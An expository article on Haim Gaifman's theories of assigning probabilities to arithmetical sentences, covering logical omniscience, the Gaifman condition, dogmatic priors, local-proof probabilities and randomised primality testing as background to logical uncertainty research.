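# Haim Gaifman's Probabilities for Arithmetical Statements and Their Place in Logical Uncertainty Research

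## Gaifman, and why probability theory allows no doubt about theorems

Haim Gaifman is a logician and philosopher at Columbia University who worked out how to assign probabilities to the sentences of a formal language, including those of arithmetic. In 1964 he gave a general theory of these probabilities for a reasoner with unlimited powers of deduction. Forty years later he proposed a theory for reasoners with limited powers, who may therefore doubt an arithmetical statement that a proof or a long enough calculation would settle. This kind of doubt is called logical uncertainty. In 2015 and 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the safety of advanced AI, used parts of Gaifman's work in its research on logical uncertainty.

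Gaifman took his master's degree at the Hebrew University in 1958. His first result, found as a student, was that context-free and categorial grammars are equivalent. He then worked on the foundations of probability as research assistant to Rudolf Carnap, the philosopher who tried to build a logic of inductive reasoning. In 1962 he finished a doctorate at Berkeley under the logician Alfred Tarski, writing on infinite Boolean algebras (structures that obey the laws of "and", "or" and "not"). Columbia University's faculty page, *Haim Gaifman*, also credits him with iterated ultrapowers, a technique in set theory, and with work on models of arithmetic. Before he went to Columbia, he was professor of mathematics at the Hebrew University, where he also taught philosophy. His theory of probability takes up a question of Carnap's using the tools of Tarski's school.

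### Logical omniscience

In ordinary probability theory, if A implies B, then P(A) is at most P(B), because every way for A to be true is also a way for B to be true. For example, a card is at least as likely to be red as to be a heart.

Let A be "1+1=2" and let B be any theorem of mathematics. In logic, "if A then B" fails only when A is true and B is false. A theorem is never false, so 1+1=2 implies B, no matter how long B's proof is or how unrelated it is to 1+1=2. By the rule, B must then be at least as probable as 1+1=2. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) applied this argument to the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, then anyone who obeys the laws of probability must be as sure of this as of 1+1=2. Since everybody gives 1+1=2 probability 1, every theorem must also get probability 1, and everything a theorem rules out must get 0. Two statements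 that imply each other must also get the same probability, even if nobody has noticed the connection. This is logical omniscience, the assumption that a reasoner is certain of everything that follows logically from what it accepts.

No actual reasoner is like that. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of exponents n for which he took 2^n−1 to be prime. He wrongly included 67. The number 2^67−1 is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, which equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. His mistake was understandable, since nobody knew those factors until the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented them in 1903.

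Standard probability theory cannot represent Mersenne's belief that 2^67−1 is prime. It starts from a set of possible worlds, spreads a total weight of 1 over them, and identifies an event with a set of worlds. The probability of rain tomorrow, for example, is the total weight of the worlds in which it rains tomorrow. But 2^67−1 is prime in none of the worlds, so that event is the empty set, which has weight 0 however the weights are spread. The same empty set also stands for "2^67−1 is even" and "1+1=3", so the framework cannot represent Mersenne's error as more sensible than believing either of those.

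Suppose we added some worlds in which the number is prime. In such a world, the two factors above would have to multiply to something else. Schoolbook multiplication takes them to 2^67−1 in about a hundred single-digit products and some carrying, so at least one of these steps would have to come out differently, and Mersenne's belief doesn't determine which. The ordinary rules of arithmetic also let us derive every other falsehood from a single false sum, so if the world kept those rules, every number in it would equal every other.

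Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish this kind of ignorance from the more familiar kind using the example of a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone may know which program the computer runs but not know its output, because the input came from a coin toss they did not see. Possible worlds represent this uncertainty well, with one set of worlds for heads and another for tails. Or the person may know everything about the set-up but not have had time to work out what the program does. They could then resolve the doubt just by thinking, without observing anything more.

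The ideal of logical omniscience doesn't help us tell good guesses from bad ones, though some philosophers defend it on the grounds that probability theory describes an ideal reasoner and people often fall short of ideals. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the 10^100th digit of π and gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10. That seems right, even though the digit is a fixed number that nobody drew at random, and no one had proved, when Yuan wrote, that the digits of π are evenly distributed in the long run. Yet the laws of probability allow only a probability of 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine. Yuan's assignment therefore violates the laws whatever the digit is, while someone who was certain without reason that it is 9 would satisfy them if the guess happened to be correct.

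### Good, Savage and Hacking

Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Good saw that a reasoner needs logical omniscience to satisfy both the consistency rules of probability and Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. He suggested weaker consistency rules that a limited reasoner could satisfy.

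The statistician L. J. Savage gave the problem its best-known form in 1967, as a difficulty for the theory of personal probability, which he had done much to build. In that theory, a person's probabilities show in the bets they are willing to make. Savage wrote that someone who had to risk money on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize was worth. He asked whether the theory could make allowance for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" The worry is fair, because judging whether a computation is worth doing requires a probability for its result, and for a digit of π the theory allows only 0 and 1.

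The philosopher Ian Hacking took up the question in the same year. He pointed out that the difficulty is general, not specific to π, and proposed changing what counts as possible. A statement stays possible for a person until that person has proved its negation, and the usual rules of probability apply only across the logical connections that the person has established. On this view, "2^67−1 is prime" was possible for Mersenne in 1644, so he could coherently give it a high probability, but it was impossible for Cole in 1903 because he had proved it false.

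This removes the absurdity, at the price of making possibility relative to a person and a date. It also leaves a large hole. As Garrabrant and colleagues object, a relaxation of this sort permits intermediate probabilities before a proof arrives but gives no guidance on what they should be. Mersenne may say 0.9 or 0.0001, and both are in order. (Gaifman, too, would criticise the proposal in 2004.)

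### The 1964 theory

Gaifman's first paper on the subject appeared three years before this exchange. It belongs to Carnap's programme of attaching probabilities to sentences of artificial languages, and is not meant to accommodate Mersenne's case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap meant the rules of inductive logic in these languages to be continuous with the deductive rules. But he worked mainly with sentences that have no quantifiers, such as "a is red and b is not", and with small universes in which "everything is red" is just short for a finite list of such sentences.

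Mathematics needs a richer language, such as a first-order language, which has names, predicates, the connectives "and", "or" and "not", and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists", which range over objects. The claim that 2^67−1 is prime becomes "for all x and all y, if x times y equals 2^67−1, then x is 1 or y is 1". The standard axioms for the natural numbers in such a language are those of Peano arithmetic (PA). They describe how zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication behave, and they allow proof by induction, in which we show that a property holds of every number by showing that it holds of 0 and passes from each number to the next.

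Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, published in the *Israel Journal of Mathematics*, defined probabilities on all the sentences of a first-order language. Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, later contrasted the usual practice of treating events as sets with their own of describing them in a language. "2^67−1 is prime" and "1+1=3" are true in the same set of worlds, the empty set, but they are different sentences, so a function on sentences could in principle give them different numbers.

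What stops it is the further requirement that the function be coherent. Fix some axioms T, for instance those of PA. Garrabrant and colleagues, who credit the conditions to Gaifman and count the Polish logician Jerzy Łoś (1955) as a forerunner, call an assignment P coherent when it obeys three rules:

- If T proves A, then P(A) = 1.
- If T refutes A, then P(A) = 0.
- If T proves that A and B are not both true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

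Logical omniscience rests on the rule that if T proves that A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). Under that assumption, A and not-B exclude each other, so P(A or not-B) = P(A) + P(not-B), and this sum can't exceed 1. B and not-B also exclude each other, and "B or not-B" is a theorem, so P(not-B) = 1 − P(B). Substituting this into the sum gives P(A) + 1 − P(B) ≤ 1, and therefore P(A) ≤ P(B).

Gaifman's theorem describes every function that obeys these rules. Call a set of sentences a complete consistent extension of T if it contains T, contains no contradiction, and settles every question that the language can express by including either the sentence or its negation. Such an extension is the nearest thing in this theory to a possible world. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) puts Gaifman's result in plain words: a coherent P amounts to a weighted mixture of all the consistent ways to assign truth values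 to sentences. In symbols, there is a probability measure μ on the complete consistent extensions of T such that

P(A) = μ(the set of extensions that contain A).

The proof works roughly as follows. We can list all the sentences of the language and take the first n. There are 2^n ways to assign true or false to them. Assignments that contradict T get probability 0 by the second rule. The others exclude one another, and T proves that one of them must hold, so their probabilities add up to 1. The probability of any sentence on the list is the total for the assignments that mark it true. When sentence n+1 joins the list, each assignment splits in two, and the two new probabilities add up to the old one, so the probabilities stay consistent as the list grows. If this continues forever, the surviving assignments grow into complete consistent extensions of T, and their probabilities determine the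 measure μ. Conversely, any probability measure over the extensions yields a coherent P.

An example shows how much freedom this leaves, and where. Let C be the sentence "PA is consistent", which logicians can write as a statement about numbers. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that sufficiently strong axiom systems cannot prove their own consistency. If PA proves only true statements, it can neither prove nor refute C, so some complete extensions of PA contain C and others contain not-C. Give the first group a total weight of 0.7 and the second 0.3. Let M be Mersenne's sentence, "2^67−1 is prime".

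| Sentence | Extensions with C (weight 0.7) | Extensions with not-C (weight 0.3) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | true | false | 0.7 |
| not-C | false | true | 0.3 |
| M | false | false | 0 |
| not-M | true | true | 1 |
| if C then M | false | true | 0.3 |

Any number from 0 to 1 would have been as coherent as 0.7. Each column also contains infinitely many extensions that differ over other undecidable sentences, and the column's weight can be divided among them in any way. But M has probability 0 however the weights are spread, because PA refutes it by multiplying out the two factors, so every extension of PA contains not-M. The same reasoning applies to any sentence that the axioms decide. If they prove it, it is in every extension and has probability 1, and if they refute it, it is in none and has probability 0.

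So the theory allows doubt only about sentences that the reasoner's axioms can't settle. Mathematicians seldom have doubts about sentences that are provably beyond PA, and more often wonder about conjectures that somebody may settle. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues cited the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, as a statement with a good deal of evidence behind it and no proof. If a coherent reasoner's axioms settle the hypothesis, the reasoner has to give it probability 1 or 0 from the start, and a mathematician who accepts those axioms and puts it at 95% is incoherent.

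Computers, like mathematicians, can't be coherent. *Inductive Coherence* states that no computable distribution is coherent, and for PA the proof is short. Suppose a program could calculate coherent probabilities to within a quarter. It could then separate the sentences with estimates above one half from the rest. All the theorems would be in the first group and all the refutable sentences in the second, but computability theory shows that no program can separate the two. At best, a reasoner would approach coherence by thinking forever, and MIRI came to use coherence as this kind of limit.

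Even as a description of that end state, the three rules allow a strange case, an extension that contains not-C. It includes the sentence "some number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA", but it also includes a separate denial for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. No contradiction follows, because a proof can use only finitely many of these denials. Gaifman needed a separate condition, on sentences with quantifiers, to exclude such cases.

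## The Gaifman condition and learning from evidence

The condition that Gaifman added ties the probability of a general statement to the probabilities of its instances. For every property F that the language can express,

P(for all n, F(n)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(F(0) and F(1) and ... and F(n)).

The limit always exists because each conjunction implies the shorter ones and so can't be more probable than they are. The rule for "there exists" is similar, with "or" in place of "and". Gaifman stated the condition in his 1964 paper, and the logicians Dana Scott and Peter Krauss named it after him two years later.

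Let F(n) be "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in PA". If PA is consistent, every F(n) is true, and PA can prove each one by decoding n and checking. Every conjunction on the right then has probability 1, so the limit is 1. The Gaifman condition therefore requires C, the sentence "PA is consistent", to have probability 1. Giving 0.7 to C and 0.3 to not-C is coherent but violates this condition.

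The same reasoning extends to every sentence of arithmetic. PA settles any sentence about particular numbers, such as 7 × 8 = 56, by calculation. If we put "for all n" in front of a formula of this kind and the result is true, all its instances have probability 1, and so does the general statement. If the result is false, some number is a counterexample, and every conjunction that includes that instance has probability 0, so the general statement does too. The argument also works for "there exists", and we can repeat it for each quantifier we add. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) uses this induction to prove that only one coherent function over PA satisfies the condition, the one that gives 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one.

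So the condition is no help to someone who is unsure of a theorem. It is useful for generalisations about the physical world.

### Generalising about a coin

Suppose someone thinks that a coin is either fair or lands heads every time, and gives each possibility probability 1/2. Statisticians call such starting probabilities a prior. The probability that the first n tosses are all heads is

1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2^n.

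The second term goes to 0 as n grows, so by the Gaifman condition "all tosses are heads" has probability 1/2. The prior probability of ten heads is 1025/2048. After ten heads, the probability that all tosses are heads is therefore 1/2 divided by 1025/2048, which is 1024/1025, or about 0.999.

Someone who is certain that a coin is fair gives n heads in a row probability 1/2^n. This tends to 0 as n grows, so "all tosses are heads" gets probability 0. No finite run of heads can change that, because conditioning on the run only divides 0 by a positive number. Gaifman and Snir describe a prior as dogmatic to the extent that it gives probability 0 to sentences that could be true.

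Coherence alone doesn't guarantee that someone who is certain of every instance of a generalisation will believe the generalisation. Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012) give a counterexample in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, restated here for the coin. Suppose the tosses are numbered by the ordinary numbers plus some extra, "non-standard" ones that the language has no names for, and the only toss that lands tails has a non-standard number. Someone certain of this gives probability 1 to heads on every toss that has a name, but probability 0 to "all tosses are heads". However many heads they saw, they would not come to believe the generalisation.

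Mercier and colleagues state that the Gaifman condition holds automatically once every world contains only the ordinary numbers, but this isn't right as it stands. Someone could be certain that the coin lands tails exactly once, yet give probability 0 to tails on each particular toss, as in a lottery with a ticket for every number and each ticket equally likely to win. Coherence permits this because its rules cover only sums of finitely many probabilities. Every finite run of heads then has probability 1, but "all tosses are heads" has probability 0, even though every number is ordinary.

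The missing assumption is countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. Most probability theorists accept it, though Hutter and colleagues note that some people see no need for it, because real experience is always finite. In worlds with only the ordinary numbers, the Gaifman condition amounts to this rule. Anyone who rejects the rule has reason to reject the condition too, but without the condition they have no guarantee of learning generalisations from instances.

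### Worlds with the same arithmetic

The 1982 paper turns the coin example into a general theory. Gaifman and Snir start with the language of arithmetic and add finitely many "empirical" symbols, such as a predicate H, where H(n) means that toss n lands heads. Numbers, addition and multiplication are the same in every world and only the empirical symbols vary, so 13 is prime in every world, but toss 13 lands heads in some and tails in others.

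This language can describe patterns in an infinite sequence, which Carnap's quantifier-free sentences cannot. It can express that half of all coin tosses land heads in the long run, or that the tosses follow some computable rule. With other empirical symbols, it can describe sequences of measurements or the continuous path of a particle through space.

In this framework, the probabilities of sentences such as "toss 3 is heads and toss 5 is tails" determine the probabilities of all other sentences. For example, "heads comes up infinitely often" is written in the formal language as "for every n, there exists a toss after n that is heads". With a fair coin, the probability of at least one heads in the k tosses after toss n is 1 − 1/2^k. This tends to 1 as k grows, so by the Gaifman condition "there exists a toss after n that is heads" has probability 1. That holds for every n, so applying the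 condition again gives the whole sentence probability 1.

A sentence with no empirical symbols is true in every world or in none, so it gets probability 1 or 0. "2^67−1 is prime" gets 0, and the correct claim about the 10^100th digit of π gets 1. "PA is consistent" also gets 1, although a reasoner who is only required to be coherent could be unsure of it. The theory therefore models uncertainty about empirical matters, such as coins and particles, but not logical uncertainty.

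No formula of arithmetic can define a probability function P of this kind over all the sentences. This follows from a theorem of Tarski, Gaifman's doctoral supervisor. Logicians give every sentence a code number, so that formulas about numbers can also describe sentences. Suppose some formula True(x) held for exactly the code numbers of the true sentences of arithmetic. Gödel's methods would then let us construct a sentence L, with code number k, that is equivalent to "k does not satisfy True". But k satisfies True exactly when L is true, so L would be true exactly when it is false. No such formula can therefore exist. If arithmetic could define P, however, "the sentence with code number x has probability above 1/2" would be such a formula.

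Gaifman and Snir get around this by calling a prior definable (or computable) when its values on quantifier-free empirical sentences are definable (or computable). The fair-coin prior is then computable, because it assigns probability 1/2^k to any particular results of k different tosses. Mercier and colleagues object that the definition covers only sentences whose only arithmetical content is the names of numbers, whereas arithmetic was added to state richer hypotheses. The objection is fair if we want probabilities that somebody could compute. The definition still lets us rank priors by complexity, and the 1982 results on dogmatism depend on that ranking.

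### Convergence in the long run

Suppose that evidence arrives one sentence at a time, and that any two worlds differ on at least one of these sentences. The results of all the tosses meet this requirement if H is the only empirical symbol. Gaifman and Snir proved that the probability of any sentence A given the evidence so far tends to 1 if A is true and to 0 if it is false, except in a set of worlds with prior probability 0. This holds even for sentences that no finite number of tosses could settle, such as "heads comes up infinitely often".

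The proof uses a standard theorem about martingales, which are quantities whose present value equals the average of the values they may take next. The probability of A is a martingale because, before each toss, it equals the average of the values it would have after heads and after tails, weighted by the probability of each. A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges to a limit with probability 1. All the evidence together determines a single world, in which A is either true or false, so the limit is 1 or 0.

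A second part of the theorem concerns people who start with different priors. For example, a sceptic might give "the coin always lands heads" a probability of only 1/1000 and otherwise take the coin to be fair. Ten heads raise the sceptic's probability to 1024/2023, or about 0.51, while the person who started at 1/2 reaches about 0.999. After twenty heads, both are above 0.999.

In general, if two people's priors are compatible, which for definable priors means that they give probability 0 to the same sentences, then with probability 1 their largest disagreement over any sentence in the language shrinks to 0 as they see more evidence. This can happen even when neither person's predictions settle down. If the coin alternates between heads and tails, both people may keep switching between expecting heads and expecting tails, but their probabilities will still get closer to each other. Someone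 who is certain that the coin is fair, however, always gives probability 0 to "all tosses are heads" and never comes to agree with the other two.

Gaifman and Snir call this only an "inner justification" of learning from experience, because "with probability 1" means according to the prior itself. A person who is certain that the coin is fair will never learn that it always lands heads. This is consistent with the theorem, since that person's prior gives such worlds probability 0. The theorem does not show that one prior is better than another.

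The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. A sceptic who starts at a probability of 10^−300 needs about a thousand heads in a row to reach one half, and because the starting probability can be arbitrarily low, no fixed number of heads is enough for every sceptic.

### The price of open-mindedness

Gaifman and Snir proved that no definable prior can avoid dogmatism by giving every consistent hypothesis nonzero probability.

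For any computable prior, we can construct a sequence of coin tosses by making each toss heads if the probability of heads given the earlier tosses is at most 1/2, and tails otherwise. Each toss then has probability at most 1/2 given the earlier ones, so the first m tosses together have probability at most 1/2^m, and the entire sequence has probability 0. Yet "the coin follows this rule" is a consistent hypothesis.

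For example, suppose the prior is half "always heads" and half "fair coin". The first toss lands heads with probability 3/4, so we choose tails. That rules out "always heads" and leaves the fair coin. Each later toss then lands heads with probability exactly 1/2, so we choose heads from then on. The hypothesis "tails once, then heads forever" therefore has probability 0. After a million tosses that fit it, someone with this prior still gives the next heads a probability of 1/2.

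The full proof must also account for programs that may only be able to approximate a probability, and so can't always determine whether the exact value is 1/2 or slightly more. Gaifman and Snir therefore allow a small margin, which gives a bound such as 0.51 instead of 1/2, and the probability of the sequence still goes to 0.

They took the idea from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who had used a similar construction against Carnap's inductive logic. The idea also applies to the universal prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, which was meant to learn any computable pattern. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) uses a generalisation of Putnam's argument to show that no prior is universal in this sense.

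Moving half the total weight to "tails once, then heads for ever" adds the missing hypothesis to the coin prior, but the construction then produces a new sequence with probability 0, which is heads, tails, then heads for ever. Gaifman and Snir use the arithmetical hierarchy to show that this always happens. The hierarchy ranks definitions by how many times "for all" and "there exists" alternate in them. Computable priors are at the bottom, and limit-computable priors are one level up. A program can keep revising its estimates of a limit-computable prior so that they converge on the right values, without ever indicating how close they are.

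For every prior, there is a strictly less dogmatic one on the same level, so no level has a least dogmatic prior. But the next level up has a prior that gives positive probability to every sentence that has positive probability under at least one prior on the level below. Gaifman and Snir conclude that non-dogmatism comes "at the price of higher complexity". For a language with H as its only empirical symbol, the complexity required is as follows.

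| Hypotheses that should all get positive probability | Simplest kind of prior that can do this |
|---|---|
| All rules on one computable list, such as all repeating patterns | Computable |
| All computable rules | Limit-computable |
| All consistent sentences "for all n, F(n)", where finitely many tosses settle each F(n) | Limit-computable |
| All consistent sentences | Not definable in arithmetic |

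The last row depends on a single sentence, T. If we list the sentences of pure arithmetic as A0, A1, A2 and so on, T is the hypothesis that, for every n, toss n is heads exactly when An is true. Arithmetic alone can't define truth, but with H we can express T in a few clauses. For example, the toss for "not A" is heads exactly when the toss for A is tails, and the toss for "for all x, F(x)" is heads exactly when the tosses for all its instances are. Only one sequence of tosses satisfies these clauses.

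Suppose a definable prior gave T positive probability. Then An would be true exactly when "T and toss n is heads" had positive probability. That would define truth in arithmetic, which Tarski showed is impossible. Every definable prior therefore gives T probability 0.

### Universal hypotheses and the limits of computation

Hutter and colleagues wanted a prior for artificial reasoners that have to combine logic with uncertain knowledge. They took over the ideas of the 1982 paper and extended them to higher-order logic, whose quantifiers range over properties and functions as well as objects. They also worked out exactly when someone can learn a generalisation from its instances. After n successes,

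P(for all x, F(x), given the first n instances) = P(for all x, F(x)) / P(the first n instances).

The numerator of this fraction is constant, so the ratio tends to 1 exactly when the numerator is positive and the denominator decreases to it. The Gaifman condition guarantees this convergence, and non-dogmatism guarantees that the numerator is positive.

The non-dogmatism has to be limited. In a language whose only name is "a", the sentence "a is red, and something is not red" can be true only if the thing that isn't red has no name. Under the Gaifman condition, this sentence has probability 0, because only things with names count. Hutter and colleagues therefore require positive probability only for sentences that can be true when everything has a name.

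A prior that meets both requirements is easy to describe. We list all these sentences, choose for each a world without nameless exceptions in which it is true, and give the i-th chosen world the weight 1/(i(i+1)). The weights add up to 1, and every sentence on the list gets at least the weight of its own world. But this is not an algorithm, because no program can determine in general which sentences belong on the list.

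To get probabilities that a program can approximate, Mercier and colleagues drop the Gaifman condition and require only coherence with the theorems of PA. They go through all the sentences in order and accept each one unless PA and the sentences accepted so far refute it, in which case they accept its negation. A program can approximate this by treating each sentence as unrefuted until it finds a refutation, and then correcting its choices. By mixing several such collections with different starting assumptions, they get intermediate probabilities that are coherent and limit-computable. They don't think this is good enough for actual reasoners, because the value at any finite stage may be far too high or far too low.

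We might still hope that a limit-computable reasoner can keep part of the Gaifman condition. A sentence is Π1 if it has the form "for all n, F(n)" and a calculation can settle each F(n). An example is "this program never halts", where F(n) is "the program has not halted after n steps". As the reasoner checks more and more instances of a true Π1 sentence and finds no exception, it seems that the probability it assigns to the sentence should tend to 1.

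Will Sawin and Abram Demski found the drawback of this at a MIRI workshop in July 2013. Their theorem appeared in MIRI's *New report* (2014) and concerns Π2 sentences, which have the form "for all n there exists an m such that ...". One example is "this program halts on every input", which means that for every input n, the program stops after some number m of steps. If a program's probabilities converge to coherent limits, and the limit is 1 for every true Π1 sentence, then some true Π2 sentences have limits as close to 0 as we like.

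We can see why by supposing the opposite, that every true Π2 sentence had a limit of at least 0.01. A false Π2 sentence has a counterexample, some number n for which no m works. "No m works for n" is a true Π1 sentence, so its limit is 1, and by coherence the limit of the Π2 sentence is 0. We could then classify every Π2 sentence by guessing "true" whenever its current probability was above 0.005 and "false" otherwise. For each sentence, the guesses would eventually settle on the right answer. But computability theory shows that no program can do this for all Π2 sentences, even if it can revise its guesses any finite number of times. The same argument works for any positive bound.

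Sawin and Demski's theorem is about a program that is still working out which arithmetical sentences are true. The theorem doesn't already follow from the hypothesis T of 1982, because Gaifman and Snir took all the truths of arithmetic as settled from the start. If the program approaches certainty about every true Π1 sentence, it must either assign probabilities near 0 to some true Π2 sentences or be incoherent in the limit.

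## Probabilities for a reasoner with limited deduction

Gaifman's theories of 1964 and 1982 assume that the reasoner knows every theorem from the start. He dropped that assumption in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004).

In the paper, published in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, Gaifman disagrees with Isaac Levi, a philosopher who also taught at Columbia. Levi held that anyone who accepts some axioms is committed to everything that follows from them. People who miss a consequence fall short of their own commitments, and can remedy this with training or aids such as pencil, paper and computers. On this view, limited deduction is a defect to be corrected, and standard probability theory describes a reasoner without that defect.

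Gaifman regards limited deduction as an essential part of human thought. Training and computers let people deduce more, but nothing could make them see every consequence of what they accept. A being that could do so would have nothing to prove, calculate or conjecture, so a theory of its probabilities would leave out most of what mathematicians do. Levi is right that a mistake in a sum is a mistake, whatever the person's limits. But a theory that only requires knowing the answer doesn't help someone who has an hour to form an opinion about a 400-digit number.

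### Probability on a finite set of sentences

The formal proposal starts from a finite set S of sentences, the ones available to the reasoner. S may include axioms, conjectures and the lines of some calculations. A local proof is a proof in which every line belongs to S. The usual laws of probability then apply only as far as local proofs reach. For sentences in S, they amount to this:

- If A has a local proof, then P(A) = 1.
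- P(not-A) = 1 − P(A).
- If a local proof shows that A and B are not both true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).
- If a local proof shows that A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B).

A proof that uses even one line from outside S places no constraint on the reasoner, however short it is.

For example, let A be "8,051 is prime" and let D be "8,051 has no prime factor below 50". Suppose S contains both sentences, their negations and a short proof that A implies D, but none of the divisions that would settle either sentence. About one in nine numbers around 8,000 is prime, and about 14% of all numbers have no prime factor below 50. A reasoner who knows this might set P(A) = 0.11 and P(D) = 0.14. The rules allow these values, as well as 0.6 and 0.9. They forbid P(A) = 0.11 with P(D) = 0.05, because A can't be more probable than something it implies.

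Now the reasoner divides 8,051 by the fifteen primes below 50 and gets a remainder every time. Once these calculations are in S, D has a local proof and its probability has to rise to 1. The simplest way to adjust the probability of A is to condition on D, as with any other evidence. Since A implies D, the new probability of A is P(A)/P(D) = 0.11/0.14, or about 0.79. To be certain, the reasoner only has to try the nine primes from 53 to 89, because a composite number always has a prime factor no greater than its square root. The eighth of these, 83, divides 8,051 exactly, since 83 × 97 = 8,051. Adding this equation to S gives a local proof of not-A, and P(A) falls to 0.

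The reasoner obeyed the rules at every stage, even while giving a falsehood a probability of 0.79. But conditioning doesn't cover every case in which S grows. It doesn't determine the probability of a sentence that is new to S, though the local proofs may limit it. It is also undefined if the reasoner had given probability 0 to a sentence that now has a local proof.

### Why not limit the length of proofs?

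Keeping the entire language and applying the rules only to short proofs does not limit the deduction required of the reasoner, because inequalities between probabilities are transitive even though implication by short proofs is not. Suppose the limit is 100 lines, and it takes 80 lines to get from A to B and another 80 from B to C. The combined proof is over the limit, but the two short proofs require P(A) ≤ P(B) and P(B) ≤ P(C), which together give P(A) ≤ P(C), so the reasoner has to respect the long proof too. We can cut any proof into short pieces in this way, carrying earlier results along with "and", so the limit makes no difference. With a finite S, a chain of this kind matters only if its intermediate links are in S.

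In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring prove a general version of this collapse. If someone's view of what is possible respects every trivial inference, it respects every inference, because long proofs consist of trivial steps. Their solution places no logical constraints on a person's present probabilities and instead describes which probabilities the person could reach in n steps of reasoning. Transitivity deliberately fails here, since two inferences of n steps each may take more than n steps together. This describes reasoning in progress better than a fixed S does. But at any given moment it lets a person be more confident of "A and B" than of A, which Gaifman's rules forbid whenever S contains the step from "A and B" to A.

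### The local algebra

Chains of local proofs sort the sentences of S into groups. Two sentences are in the same group only if such chains lead from each to the other, and sentences in the same group have the same probability. The local algebra is the structure that "and", "or" and "not" form on these groups. In the 1964 theory, "83 × 97 = 8,051" and "1+1=2" are equivalent because both are theorems, but in a local algebra they can be in different groups, so a reasoner can be certain of one and unsure of the other.

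Rules that compare only two or three sentences at a time can permit inconsistent probabilities. Suppose S contains three sentences, which say that the 10^100th digit of π is 1, 2 and 3 respectively, along with proofs that no two of them are both true, but no sentences with "or". A reasoner could then give each a probability of 1/2. Someone who accepted these probabilities might pay 50 cents for a one-dollar bet on each digit, spending $1.50 to win back at most $1.

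A stronger version of the theory excludes this. It uses all the ways of marking the sentences of S true or false that respect the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and agree with the local proofs. The reasoner's probabilities must come from a single set of weights on these markings that add up to 1, with each sentence's probability equal to the total weight of the markings that make it true. This is a finite version of the 1964 theorem, with markings of S in place of complete extensions. It requires more computation, because n unrelated sentences have 2^n possible markings, and nobody knows a fast general method for finding out whether any acceptable marking exists.

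### Hacking and Garber

Hacking had already let people doubt whatever they do not know to be true, but he deliberately did not require their knowledge to be closed under even simple inferences. As Skipper and Bjerring recount, the philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1985 that this counts people as rational as long as they haven't noticed their own incoherence. Gaifman wanted more structure, so if S contains proofs of A and of "if A then B", and B is also in S, the reasoner must be certain of B even if they haven't noticed the connection.

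The philosopher Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, had proposed another restricted theory in 1983. The orbit of Mercury is a standard example of the problem of old evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that the orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for it. The evidence was already certain, so conditioning on it could not raise the probability of Einstein's theory. People learned instead that the theory implies the evidence. Garber therefore adds sentences of the form "T entails E" to a language limited to the problem at hand. These sentences can have probabilities between 0 and 1 until somebody finds the derivation.

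Garber's language is still closed under "and", "or" and "not", so the reasoner has to be certain of every tautology in it, and Eells pointed out that some of these are extremely complex. The stronger version of Gaifman's theory is open to a similar complaint. Garber also treats "T entails E" as a single unanalysed sentence, and nothing ties its probability to the steps of the derivation. But S can contain those steps, which is why fifteen divisions could raise the probability that 8,051 is prime before the reasoner had settled the question.

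### Testing for primes

Computer scientists had relied on something like probabilities for arithmetical statements since the 1970s, when Michael Rabin published a fast randomised test for primes. To test a number n, a program picks a smaller number at random and uses it in a calculation that may show that n is composite (has factors other than 1 and itself). Primes always pass, but a composite number passes with probability at most 1/4, so it passes k independent tests with probability at most 4^−k.

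A composite number has at most a 4^−10 chance of passing ten tests, which is less than one in a million. The probability that a number n is composite given that it passed also depends on the prior probability that n is prime, so it can be higher than 4^−10. Gaifman works through the case in which this prior is at least 1/1000. That is reasonable for a number of up to about 430 digits picked at random, since about one in a thousand numbers of that size is prime.

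The prior odds are then at least 1 to 999 in favour of "prime". Ten passes are at least 4^10 = 1,048,576 times as likely if n is prime as they are if it is composite, so by Bayes' theorem the new odds are at least

1,048,576 / 999, or about 1,050 to 1.

The probability that n is prime is therefore above 1 − 2^−10, or about 0.999. After fifty passes it is above 1 − 2^−90, because 4^50 = 2^100 and 999 is less than 2^10.

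So ten tests guarantee an error probability of at most about one in a thousand, not one in a million. A lower prior weakens the guarantee. If only one in a billion candidates were prime, a number that passed ten tests could still be about 950 times as likely to be composite as prime.

The figure 1/4 comes from the program's random choices, and even a logically omniscient reasoner can accept it. But such a reasoner's prior could only be 0 or 1, so anyone who becomes more confident as the tests accumulate is using a probability that the standard theory doesn't allow.

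Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena later published a method that determines with certainty whether a number is prime, in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of digits. Certainty about large primes therefore doesn't require an impractically slow algorithm, but the method still takes time, and a person who hasn't run it on a number can still be uncertain whether that number is prime. Rabin's test is much faster in practice, so people can still choose between a quick answer that is very probably right and a slower one that is certain.

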